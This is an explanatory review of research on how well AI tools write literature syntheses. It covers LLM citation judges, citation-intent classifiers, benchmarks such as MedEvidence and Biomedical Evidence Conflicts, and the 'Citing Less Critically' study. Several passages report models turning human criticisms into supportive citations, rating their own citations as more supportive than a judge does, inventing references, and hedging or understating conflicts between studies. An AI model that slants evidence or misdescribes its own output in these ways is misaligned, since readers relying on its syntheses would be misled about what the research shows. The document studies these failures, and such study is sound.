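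All these models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones were not reliably more accurate. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did worse than their predecessors, so later models need to be tested separately.

In a synthesis, this kind of broadening removes details that could explain why studies disagree. Suppose one trial found that a drug helped adults over six weeks and another found that it did not help children over a year. If the tool records these findings as "the drug works" and "the drug does not work", it loses the likely reason for the difference before comparing them. A sentence-level check may miss this, since the models Liu and colleagues tested did poorly at recognising claims broader than their source.

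### How far to trust the scores

Most of these numbers come from LLM judges reading only part of a paper. A judge that reads only the abstract can reject a good citation because the abstract omits the relevant result, or accept a bad one because the abstract states a finding more strongly than the full paper does. Jeong had the full text of 149 cited papers judged and got 16.1% unsupported, close to the 15.9% from abstracts, but with so few papers the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

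Other tests use different evidence. OpenScholar scores citations against the passages the model received, so a model can score well by representing a passage faithfully, even if that passage is misleading out of context. In ScholarQA-CS2, some systems supply only a source's title, and the judge can then award half credit, although a title that shows a paper is on the right subject rarely shows what it found.

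Jeong's two judges, both capable models, disagreed more about how many citations gave partial support than about how many gave none. The first judge rated 46.7% of citations as partial support, and the second rated 28.1% that way. Their rates of full support were about 37% and 61%, a gap of 24 points, while their rates of no support differed by only five points. The estimate of how often a citation fully supports its sentence therefore depends heavily on which model is the judge.

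A "partial" rating can also hide serious errors. Jeong had 25 "partial" citations judged again under a stricter rule, which rejected papers that were irrelevant, studied the wrong population or had findings in the wrong direction. Ten failed. Jeong estimates that reclassifying such cases would raise the share of unsupported citations to about 25%. Applying the same failure rate to the first judge's larger "partial" group would give about 35%, but 25 citations are too few to be conclusive.

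Hwang and colleagues compared an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with fifteen researchers in AI and language processing, who read 80 claims from ScholarQA-CS2 reports and the excerpts cited for them. The judge agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Excluding reports from Elicit, a tool whose claims the researchers often found confusing, raised agreement to 75% and 81%.

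In 85% of the disagreements over claims, the judge rated the claim fully supported and the researcher did not. These cases made up about 26% of all claims, while the judge was stricter on about 5%. On this sample, the judge's citation recall would have been roughly 22 points too high by the researchers' standard. A benchmark can still rank tools correctly if its judge is equally lenient towards all of them, but the confusion over Elicit suggests that leniency is not always equal.

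Jeong found the opposite pattern. In a sample of 50 citations, weighted towards likely errors and disputed cases, a non-expert human marked 6 as unsupported, GLM-5.1 marked 18 and Opus marked 11. Agreement with the human, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Opus. The two models agreed more with each other, with a kappa of 0.755 on a larger sample. Jeong leaves it to domain experts to decide whether the models were too strict or the human accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim.

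Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. Hwang and colleagues told researchers in the field to accept a claim only if the sources supported every aspect of it, whereas Jeong's annotator decided whether a biomedical abstract offered any support at all. Neither result gives a correction that would work for other judges and subjects. Jeong's result also shows that agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right, because both may make the same mistakes.

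Researchers often take a shortcut to validate a benchmark: they ask people which of two reports they prefer and compare the choices with the benchmark's scores. Hwang and colleagues found that ScholarQA-CS2's citation scores matched people's choices, including ties, only about 42% of the time. Even experts agreed with each other on only 55% of pairs. People prefer reports for many reasons, so a benchmark whose total score matches their preferences may still measure citations badly. Hwang and colleagues recommend having people check each measure separately, with instructions that mirror those given to the judge.

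### What a perfect score would leave untested

Even a synthesis with perfect recall and precision could rest on poor evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Adequacy depends on factors such as the study's design, date and population. A tiny uncontrolled study fully supports a sentence that accurately reports its result, but a patient should not choose a treatment based on that study.

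Citation scores can also reward tools for leaving out useful sentences. "No trial has tested this drug in children" may be the most important statement in a synthesis, yet no individual trial can support it. Unless a review contains the claim, it counts as unsupported, and a tool could raise its recall by deleting it. "Trials disagree about this drug" has a related problem. Supporting it takes at least two sources read together, so a checker that reads them one at a time would count it as unsupported.

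Jeong scored this kind of candour separately. Each question had a checklist of facts the answer should mention, uncertainties it should acknowledge, claims it should back with evidence and errors it should avoid. For a question about treating Alzheimer's disease by clearing waste from the brain, the answer had to acknowledge that no therapy aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system had entered trials for the disease.

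On 656 of the hardest questions, GLM-5.1 with search tools earned 77.7% of the credit for avoiding errors and 17.1% for backing claims with evidence, but only 5.5% for acknowledging uncertainty. The low scores are partly due to Jeong choosing questions that GLM-5.1 and two other models had already failed. GLM-5.1 also declined to attempt many hard questions, and an empty answer contains no errors but also no acknowledgment of uncertainty.

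## What has citation-stance analysis found?

Citation-stance analysis labels each citation in a text and compares the share of each label with a baseline, such as its share in human-written texts. However, researchers use "stance" for two different properties, and most results so far concern the one less useful for detecting manufactured consensus.

### Citation intent and evidence direction

Citation intent is whether a citing sentence supports, contrasts with or only mentions the cited work. Evidence direction is the side of a question that the cited study's finding favours, regardless of how the citing sentence presents it.

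The ten hypothetical back-pain studies show how a citation's stance can differ from the cited study's finding about the treatment. If one of the three no-effect studies contains the sentence "Like Lee, we found no effect", that is a supporting citation of a study that counts against the treatment. If one of the favourable studies contains the sentence "Unlike Ortiz, who found a large benefit, we found a small one", the citation is contrasting, although both studies favour the treatment. A careful review might describe all ten results in neutral language, and then every citation in it could count as a mention.

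The share of contrasting citations therefore cannot show whether a synthesis chose its studies fairly. Judging that requires knowing the direction of each study's findings. Citation intent gives a weaker clue by showing whether the writer contrasts studies or only lists them.

### How programs classify citation intent

Simone Teufel and colleagues published an early automatic citation classifier in 2006 that used rules and features of the text. Two datasets of hand-labelled citations later became the standard tests. David Jurgens and colleagues released ACL-ARC in 2018, with six labels for citations in computational linguistics: background, motivation, uses, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. In 2019, Arman Cohan and colleagues released SciCite, which is larger, covers several fields and has three labels: background, method and result.

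Neither dataset has a label for disagreement alone. ACL-ARC groups contrasts with other comparisons, and SciCite's "result" label covers any comparison of findings. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) gives models an example of the "result" label in which new results contradict an earlier study, but a sentence reporting agreement would get the same label. A program could therefore score perfectly on SciCite without being able to distinguish agreement from disagreement.

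Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, compared the two main ways of building a classifier: training a small language model on labelled citations and describing the task to a general model in a prompt. They used macro-F1, which averages F1 scores across labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. The trained classifiers reached 0.70 on ACL-ARC and 0.85 on SciCite, and the best prompts reached 0.62 and 0.76. The prompted models had only 8 to 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better, and the ACL-ARC sample had only 92 citations. Models that reasoned before answering were no more accurate than the others.

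The labels "supporting", "contrasting" and "mentioning" come from scite, a subscription citation index that Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021) describe. It shows the passage around each citation and a label from a trained model. By 2021 it held more than 880 million labelled citations. Some systems now write summaries from citations labelled this way.

*Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) explains that Scite counts a citation as supporting or contrasting only if the citing paper presents evidence or a theoretical argument for or against the cited work. A sentence that calls the paper linking vaccines to autism "now-discredited" is a mention, because it adds no evidence of its own. A sentence that calls one earlier study consistent with another is also a mention.

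This rule suits research papers better than syntheses. A review that presents no new data can point out a sharp conflict between two trials, but scite would probably label both citations as mentions.

The only independent test of scite considered here is *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2023). The three librarians compared scite's labels with their own for 98 citations of retracted papers in systematic reviews and similar syntheses in pharmacy. Scite labelled 96 of the citations as mentioning, 2 as supporting and none as contrasting. The librarians labelled 39 as mentioning, 42 as supporting and 17 as contrasting.

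Rife and colleagues, who all work for scite's parent company and own shares in it, object that Bakker and colleagues defined supporting and contrasting citations differently from scite. The librarians counted a citation as supporting if the review included the retracted paper in its results without comment, and as contrasting if the review noted the retraction or criticised the research. The objection is fair, since neither definition requires the review to present evidence for or against the paper. The test therefore did not measure what scite claims to do, but that doesn't show that scite does it well. The difference in definitions also doesn't explain why scite had labels for only 98 of 313 citations to papers in its index. For the rest, it was missing either the citation or the full text of the review.

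Contrasting citations are also so rare under scite's definition that even an accurate classifier would have difficulty identifying them reliably. Scite's creators put the average shares at 92.6% mentioning, 6.5% supporting and 0.8% contrasting. At those rates, about 8 in 1,000 citations would be contrasting. A classifier that found all 8 but mislabelled 1% of the rest as contrasting would add about 10 false ones, so more than half of its "contrasting" labels would be wrong.

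### A test on 64,000 masked citations

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of citation intent in human and machine writing. This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who classified citation errors. The researchers used 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing (NLP). All the papers appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

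The team removed one citing sentence at a time from each paper, which gave 63,944 gaps. They gave a model the sentences just before and after the gap, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works originally cited there, and asked it to write a replacement sentence citing the same number of real papers. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the original and the replacement in separate calls, using the surrounding text but not the titles of the cited papers.

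One paper, which proposed a system for human-AI collaboration, originally stated that language models fail to achieve a functional "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap by writing that such models can show an emergent version of this ability, and cited a different paper. The judge labelled the original as contrasting and the replacement as supporting. The evidence direction also appears to have flipped, but the study did not label that.

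Across all the papers, about 21% of the human citations were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. All six models wrote a smaller share of contrasting citations, from 10.7% to 17.2%.

| Writer | Contrasting citations | Human contrasts that stayed contrasting |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% |
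| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% |

Five of the six models also wrote a larger share of supporting citations than people did, including GPT-5.1 (41%), Qwen (39%) and Claude (38%). The exception was Gemini, at 20%.

The totals understate how many criticisms disappeared. In 1,000 human citations, about 190 are contrasting. GPT-5.1 kept roughly 86 of these as contrasting, turned 55 into supporting citations and turned the other 49 or so into mentions. It also wrote about 50 contrasting citations where the human authors had not, which brought its total to about 140. That is a net loss of about 50, but around 100 of the original criticisms are gone. The opposite change was rarer: the models turned between 3.6% and 7.6% of supporting citations into contrasting ones, or at most 16 of the 210 or so in the same 1,000.

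The shortfall was especially clear in discussion sections, where authors compare their results with other people's. Human authors wrote contrasting citations in these sections at 1.16 times their average rate across sections, while the models wrote them at 0.49 to 0.89 times their own average.

Liu and colleagues also had each model label the intent of its own sentence. GPT-5.1 labeled 67% of its citations as supporting, while the judge labeled 41% that way. All six models rated their citations as more supportive than the judge did, which is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of how critical its text is.

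### Which papers the models chose

The models also cited different kinds of papers from those the human authors chose. The papers people cited for contrast tended to be newer and less cited (on average 2.25 years old with 322 citations) than the papers they cited in support (2.93 years old with 583 citations).

When writing contrasting citations, the models picked papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people did, a wider gap than for the other two intents. Part of this may be because papers published after the models' training ended were unavailable to them. When Liu and colleagues compared only citations of work from before 2024, the age gap for contrasting citations was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger than for the others. Unfamiliarity with recent papers therefore does not explain the whole pattern, though it could explain much of the original gap.

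The models' bias towards highly cited papers was strongest in supporting citations, where DeepSeek's choices had 4.45 times as many citations as the human authors' and GPT-5.1's had 3.59 times as many. For contrasting citations the gap was much smaller, and Qwen and Claude chose less-cited papers than people did. The abstract of *Citing Less Critically* describes the preference for both popular and older papers as stronger in contrasting citations, but the detailed results support this only for age.

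These comparisons exclude references that the team could not match to a record in a large bibliographic database. The team matched 86.7% of the human references, 81.9% of DeepSeek's, 70.5% of GPT-5.1's and 39.5% of Claude's. Many of the unmatched references were invented or had garbled titles. The differences between intents remained when the team used only the 12,556 gaps for which every writer had at least one matched reference.

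People also favoured their own work and that of their collaborators. Among citations that the team could trace through a co-author network, 7% to 10% of the human ones went to the authors themselves or to direct collaborators, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% of the models'. The human rate was highest for supporting citations. Machine citations may therefore correct this bias while adding others. However, the network covered only about a quarter of the human citations, and people may cite close colleagues more because they work on the same problems.

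Models strongly favour some papers over others even when signs of a paper's fame are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and had them choose up to ten from each set. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were invented, the years were changed, and the venues and citation counts were hidden. All eleven models' choices were far more concentrated than random selection would produce. Models from different companies also shared preferences, so using several models would not guarantee a varied set of sources. The experiment did not test which side of a disputed question the chosen papers favoured, so it does not show that the selections were one-sided.

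### How well the drop in criticism holds up

Three people checked the judge by labelling 90 of the original sentences without seeing its labels. The judge matched their majority label 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60, at the top of the range usually called moderate. Liu and colleagues write in their limitations that the labels have no human validation, but their appendix contradicts this.

The same people labelled GPT-5.1's replacements for 77 of those sentences. By majority vote, the contrasting share fell from 26% to 18% and the supporting share rose from 37% to 55%. The judge's labels showed a similar rise in the supporting share but a steeper fall in the contrasting share, from 35% to 19%. The human labels confirm the direction of both changes but suggest that the judge may exaggerate the fall in the contrasting share. However, the human labels put only about 20 sentences in the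 contrasting group before the rewrite and 14 after, too few for a precise estimate.

A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled even fewer of the citations in the models' text as contrasting (between 5% and 10%). It agreed less well with the human majority (kappa of 0.39). When the two judges disagreed, it was nearly always over whether a citation was a mention, and they rarely gave the same sentence opposite labels.

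A more basic objection is that a model that sees only the neighbouring sentences may have no way to know that the authors intended a criticism. In the theory-of-mind example, the sentence before the gap says that researchers have used the idea to improve AI reasoning, and the sentence after it introduces the authors' own system. Neither suggests that earlier work failed, so a human expert might also have filled the gap with something positive.

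This could explain why criticism disappears. The team set the models to give their most likely answer, and a model that always guesses the most likely intent will produce too few of the rarer ones. The most common human intent was mentioning, at 60%, so guessing would turn criticisms into mentions and also reduce supporting citations. However, supporting citations nearly doubled for GPT-5.1, Qwen and Claude, so something beyond missing information was pushing these models towards endorsement. Gemini produced fewer contrasting citations and about the same number of supporting ones, which is easier to explain by guesswork.

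Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 more context, using about 600 gaps split equally by the intent of the human citation. Contrasting citations made up 10.0% of its replacements when it was given the neighbouring sentences, 10.4% when it was given the whole paragraph, and 10.9% when it was given the paragraph and the paper's abstract. Live web search did not help either. The share was 10.2% with search, compared with 33.4% for the human authors.

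These results weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the missing sentence may have been the only place where the authors expressed their criticism. A sharper test would use only gaps where the surrounding text reveals that criticism. In one such gap, the next sentence begins with "However" and explains what is wrong with the methods just cited. *Citing Less Critically* does not report separate results for gaps like this.

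### Why fewer contrasts need not mean false agreement

The broad meaning of "contrasting" limits the conclusion more than the accuracy of the labels does. Liu and colleagues apply the label to contradictory findings, but also to competing approaches and to baselines, the earlier methods that a new paper tries to beat. In the example where "However" follows the gap, the citing authors praise the efficiency of a group of text-compression methods and then name a weakness that their own system fixes, without disputing any result.

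NLP papers often introduce new methods, so many of their contrasting citations may claim that the new method is better than the cited one. The study does not count these claims separately from disagreements about evidence. The models may therefore have left out mostly these claims, and that omission would matter much less to a reader who wants to know whether a treatment works.

The broad definition probably also helps to explain why 19% of the human-written citations in this study were contrasting, compared with scite's average of 0.8%. The fields differ too, but scite would leave out many of these comparisons unless the citing passage offered evidence against the earlier work. Shares from studies with different definitions are not comparable, even when the studies use the same labels.

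Newer models have also superseded these six. In August 2026, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested literature-review tools that ran on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The older results offer little basis for predicting how newer models behave. Of the six, DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to the human share of contrasting citations, while GPT-5.1 was furthest from the human share of supporting ones.

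Filling a gap in someone else's introduction also differs from writing a review. A research paper cites other work partly to defend its own method and results. A review has less of its own to defend, and its important contrasts are between the studies it cites. A model that describes earlier work too favorably in an introduction might still report a conflict between two trials when a user asks it to compare them.

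*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that job by having models, including GPT-5.5, write whole related-work sections, which discuss earlier research. The models wrote 5,200 sections for 100 computer-science papers. One measure uses a classifier with seven labels, including "similarities" and "differences", to compare how a model uses its citations with how the paper's authors used theirs. The labels still describe citation intent, and "differences" can mean that two methods differ rather than that two findings conflict. The benchmark also treats the authors' reference list as correct, so a model that copied a one-sided selection would score well.

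### The missing studies of evidence direction

Very few studies, if any, have directly tested machine-written reviews for selective citation. Such a test would involve labelling which side each cited study's finding favours, then comparing the share of findings on each side with the share in the relevant literature. Several studies come close but label something other than the side a finding favours.

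In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked search and research tools leading questions on debated topics, and labelled each statement in the answers as for, against or neutral towards the view in the question. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot. The labels describe the tool's statements, not the findings of its sources. An answer with nineteen statements for and one against would not count as one-sided, although it could badly misrepresent an evenly divided literature.

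*Super Research* (2026) proposes a score that would catch such an answer. For a controversial question, an auditor rates from 0 to 10 how much support a report gives to a thesis ($S_A$) and to its opposite ($S_B$). The score compares these with reference levels of support, $G_A$ and $G_B$:

$$E = |S_A - G_A| + |S_B - G_B|, \qquad \text{score} = \max(0,\; 100 - 5E)$$

If the reference levels for the two sides are 6 and 5, and a report's levels are 9 and 1, the error is 3 + 4 = 7 and the score is 65. The score penalises both manufactured consensus and false balance. But it rates the report as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish a lopsided choice of studies from a lopsided description of them. It also depends on reference levels that people may dispute.

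*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) does score evidence direction, but for the documents that a research agent reads rather than the ones its report cites.

Al Kalbani and colleagues studied a literature whose contents they knew in full, 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Experts had already labelled 18 of the articles as making substantial use of the term and the other 84 as mentioning it in passing. Three AI tools that received all the articles identified the 18 correctly but also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. The labels record how central the topic is to each article, not what the article found, so they cannot be used to detect one-sided selection. The errors suggest that even recent models may have trouble distinguishing a mere mention from something stronger, the distinction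 on which the two judges in *Citing Less Critically* disagreed most.

Evidence direction is harder to label than intent because a study has a direction only relative to a particular question. A trial in which a drug relieved pain but caused more falls supports the drug on the question of pain relief and counts against it on the question of falls. Systematic reviews could supply many of the labels, since they record what each included study found. A tester could ask an AI tool a review's question, then check the review for the findings of each study the tool cites. Someone would still need to read and label studies that appeared after the review or did not meet its criteria.

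## Do models report disagreement between the studies they are given?

When a research tool's report leaves out one side of a question, the search may have missed the studies on that side. Researchers can rule this out by choosing the documents themselves and giving every model the same ones. If a report still omits a disagreement between those documents, the model either missed it while reading or left it out while writing.

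In experiments of this kind, models often treat real conflicts between studies as milder than they are. They also often fail to choose a side when asked for an answer, which seems to contradict the first failure.

The earliest of these experiments, *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It gave models up to GPT-4 sets of film reviews to summarise, then deleted some of the positive or negative reviews and checked whether the tone of the summary changed to match. The tone changed too little. In GPT-4's summaries, it correlated at 0.90 with the critics' overall verdict when the sets were complete, but at 0.68 with the remaining reviews after the deletions.

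A similar test used 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting trials, removing enough trials to flip the pooled result between significant and not significant. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time. This figure is rough because the program used to interpret the summaries was unreliable. Even for summaries written by people, it found a match with the review's own meta-analysis only 69% of the time.

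### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) introduced MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question comes with the studies that the reviewers used, and asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means that there was too little to analyse.

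Annotators kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. The models received the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and the abstracts of the rest.

The first version covered 24 models. The version Polzak and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, covers 25 and adds a comparison with doctors. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' answer 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 60.4%. (Both percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 250 but not out of 284, so some questions probably weren't scored.) Without the articles, DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4%, so it was not just remembering the reviews.

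In one question, three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival. When the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, a difference that was just significant. The model answered "no difference" because all three trials had reported similar survival. This is the vote-counting error that McKenzie and Brennan warn about.

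Another question had two studies of when to start HIV drugs in patients with a fungal infection. One found a significantly higher risk of a dangerous immune reaction with early treatment, and the other found no significant difference. The model answered "higher", so in this case it did turn a disagreement into a firm conclusion. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people diagnosing the reaction in one trial knew which treatment each patient had received.

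Accuracy fell as fewer of the individual studies led to the reviewers' answer. To measure this, Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. With all the studies in view, DeepSeek V3 got 92% of the questions right when every study on its own led to the reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did.

This gap is weaker evidence about conflict between studies than it looks. When a question has only one study, DeepSeek V3 did nearly the same task to produce the agreement label as it did in the test, so its two answers will nearly always match. The trend also appeared in other models, but that may be because they find the same questions hard. Two doctors checked a sample of the agreement labels and agreed with 74% of them. Low agreement with the review also does not mean that the studies disagree with each other; the three CPR trials, for example, agreed with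 each other completely.

The models also struggled on questions with a single study, where no conflict between studies was possible, and none reached 60%. MedEvidence therefore tests the ability to judge how much a body of evidence can establish, which is a broader skill than handling conflict.

This is clearest on the "uncertain effect" questions, where every model did poorly. Models rarely chose that answer and often gave "no difference" instead. For a patient, "no difference" means that two treatments work equally well, whereas "uncertain effect" means that nobody knows whether they do.

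One such question compared daily COVID tests for pupils with ten days of isolation. The only study had missing test data and a wide confidence interval, so the reviewers drew no conclusion about infections. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and cited a ratio of 0.96 for infections with symptoms. The interval around that ratio, 0.75 to 1.22, is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. The ratio also left out infections without symptoms, which the question covered.

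Models also sometimes overstated disagreement. None of three trials of a device for closing a hole in the heart found a significant reduction in strokes in its main analysis, though one did in two secondary analyses. DeepSeek V3 called the evidence mixed and answered "uncertain effect", while the reviewers and most of the other models concluded that there was no difference.

Polzak and colleagues tried a prompt that told the models to act as Cochrane reviewers, describe each study's design and population, and grade its evidence. It helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. The models also had to summarise each article first and then answer from the summaries alone, so either the grading or details lost in the summaries could explain the drop. Shuffling the order of the studies made no significant difference to the accuracy of five models, although all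 five scored slightly lower.

For the human baseline, three doctors each answered 20 of the questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question. They scored 65%, 75% and 75%, averaging about 72%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind experts, but 60 answers are too few to establish this. The 95% margin of error on the doctors' average is at least 11 percentage points, more than their lead over DeepSeek V3. The doctors also disagreed fairly often (kappa of 0.43). Scoring 100% would mean reproducing in minutes what reviewers concluded after months with the full papers, so 72% is a fairer target for a model working under these conditions.

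None of the MedEvidence models is from 2026, and the results say little about how current ones would score.

### Recognising a real conflict

In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and separated disagreements by kind. They searched a database of biomedical relationships for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, that some papers link positively and others negatively. For each pair, they wrote a question and attached two to four abstracts. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash labeled each question with one of four evidence states, and two expert reviewers checked a sample of 5,000. The final benchmark has 3,602 questions for which both reviewers approved the label and the reference answer.

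| Evidence state | Example | Answer the benchmark expects | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible: the findings agree or complement each other | Studies link the drug interferon to low white-cell counts, and one finds that adding a second drug reduces the risk | Combine the findings | 80.5% |
| Apparent conflict: the findings look opposed, but the studies' conditions explain why | Oxidised cholesterol increases the release of a protein in artery cells, but a study of another cell type points the other way | Answer for the cell type in the question | 47.8% |
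| Substantive conflict: the findings are opposed and nothing in the abstracts explains why | Some rat studies find that a heart hormone stimulates the kidney enzyme renin, and others that it inhibits it | Choose one conclusion and mention the opposing findings as a limitation | 50.6% |
| Insufficient evidence: the abstracts do not address the question | The question is how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the studies examine how prolactin affects sodium | State that the relationship is not established | 76.7% |

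The last column is an average over eight models, which labelled each question from its abstracts. When they made mistakes, they tended to choose milder labels, calling 34.9% of the substantive conflicts merely apparent and 29.7% of the apparent conflicts compatible.

Calling a substantive conflict "apparent" is a serious error in a synthesis because it implies that differences in patients, doses or methods explain the disagreement when the abstracts don't show that. A reader would think the question had an answer for each group. In the renin example, a synthesis might attribute the opposite results to untested differences between the rat experiments.

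The opposite mistake is to treat an apparent conflict as a real one, which makes a literature look more divided than it is. Many findings that seem to contradict each other come from different settings, so *BioDivergence* (2026) tests whether models can spot a contradiction between two abstracts, identify which of 13 kinds of difference between the studies could account for it, and explain how both claims could be true or why the tension remains. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, this mistake was less common. Of the apparent conflicts, 77.5% were labelled correctly or as compatible, so at most 22.5% could have been labelled "substantive".

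Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash labelled about 79% and 78% of all questions correctly, while the weakest model, Gemma-3-27B, got 50% right. The better models probably understated conflict less often than average. They might also do better with more reasoning, since GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning turned off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with it set to minimal.

The labels are somewhat uncertain. The two reviewers approved or rejected labels that a model had already proposed, and people tend to favor a label they have already been shown. Even so, the reviewers made the same decision in only 88% of cases. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the right label to just 62% of the questions, although an agent built on the same model had originally proposed all of those labels. Whether a conflict is labeled apparent or substantive seems to depend a good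 deal on the method used to decide.

### Refusing to choose a side

Zhang and colleagues also had the models answer the questions, using two prompts. One contained only the question and the abstracts, and the other added the correct evidence state and the rule for handling it. Both included instructions to give a clear main answer and report any contrary findings.

The stronger models did well on three of the four evidence states, with pass rates usually above 85%. The questions on apparent conflicts, though, named the condition that separated the studies, such as the cell type, so the models did not have to work it out. On substantive conflicts, every model matched the reference answer on only 4% to 34% of the questions, even with the evidence state and the rule supplied.

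A model then diagnosed why 5,376 answers in this assisted version had failed to match the reference on a substantive conflict. By its diagnoses, 69.16% of them had not committed to any main conclusion and only 1.5% had misread the evidence. The 69.16% is a share of these failures, so it does not measure how often models hedge in general. Converting the diagnoses to shares of all 780 substantive conflicts makes the models easier to compare.

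| Model | Matched the reference | Chose no conclusion | Chose a different conclusion that a study supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34% | 21% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19% | 32% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 13% | 55% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 69% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 11% | 72% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 67% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7% | 75% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4% | 86% | 4% |

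Most of the remaining answers fell into the category "other", which includes borderline cases where the diagnosing model could not identify a specific fault. About a quarter of all GPT-6.1 Terra's answers were in this category.

Hedging is thus a common failure on this benchmark, though it is much rarer in the two strongest models, and it is selective. When the models received only the question and the abstracts, they committed to one position on 95% of the apparent conflicts and 10% of the substantive ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because naming the condition in the question made the apparent conflicts easier, but a model that hedged about everything could not produce a difference that large.

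The same models can both understate conflicts and hedge too much, in part because the two results come from separate tasks. In the labelling task, a model had to work out for itself whether the studies' conditions explained their disagreement, and it often decided too readily that they did. In the answers that were diagnosed, the prompt had already identified the conflict as substantive, so the models only had to decide which side had the better evidence.

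The two failures can also occur in a single sentence. The instructions for the LLM judge include an invented answer that glucose both increases and decreases a measure of dopamine activity "depending on context". If the abstracts do not say which contexts matter, this answer understates the conflict by implying that an explanation exists. It also avoids choosing a side. A model that tends to write such sentences would label many substantive conflicts as only apparent and fail to commit when asked for an answer.

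The hedging is partly good news for readers worried about manufactured consensus, because the models usually mentioned contrary findings. About 80% of the answers on substantive conflicts passed the check for covering the important evidence and counterevidence, with or without the extra help. However, the models were given only a handful of abstracts that plainly disagreed and were told to mention contrary findings. A research agent that has read fifty papers without that instruction faces a harder task.

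The MedEvidence models had the opposite tendency and rarely reported uncertainty. They were older, and they had to pick one of five short answers, so a model that leaned slightly towards "higher" could not qualify that answer. The uncertainty often had a different source too. Cochrane's reviewers may call an effect uncertain because the only trial was small or badly run, and a model can miss that even when it readily detects opposite findings in two abstracts. In both tests, the models were better at reporting what each study found than at weighing the studies against each other.

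### Should a benchmark demand one conclusion?

Whether hedging on a substantive conflict is an error depends on what counts as a good answer. Under the benchmark's rule, an answer that declines to choose fails "even if scientifically defensible".

There is a reasonable case for the rule, because a doctor has to act and a list of opposing studies leaves all the weighing to the reader. Zhang and colleagues write that reviewers chose each reference answer by the strength of the evidence and kept only questions where one conclusion clearly had more support. In one case, preliminary evidence conflicted with a randomised trial. Giving the two equal weight creates a false balance, and models often came close to this by mentioning the trial only among the limitations. The rule also allows for doubt, since an answer passes if it states a preferred conclusion and then describes the opposing evidence.

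Many of the benchmark's questions may not have a clearly better answer. The benchmark defines a substantive conflict as one that the supplied abstracts do not reconcile. Abstracts also leave out much of what reviewers use to judge a study, such as how many participants dropped out. Reviewers using GRADE would lower their rating for an unexplained conflict, but a model that did the same and called the effect uncertain would fail.

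One example in the paper makes the reference answers look doubtful. According to the reference answer, people with a certain variant of the gene MTHFR have a higher risk of bowel cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that their risk is lower, based on a meta-analysis and a review among the supplied abstracts, and the benchmark marked it wrong. A meta-analysis can be flawed, but it is normally stronger evidence than a single study.

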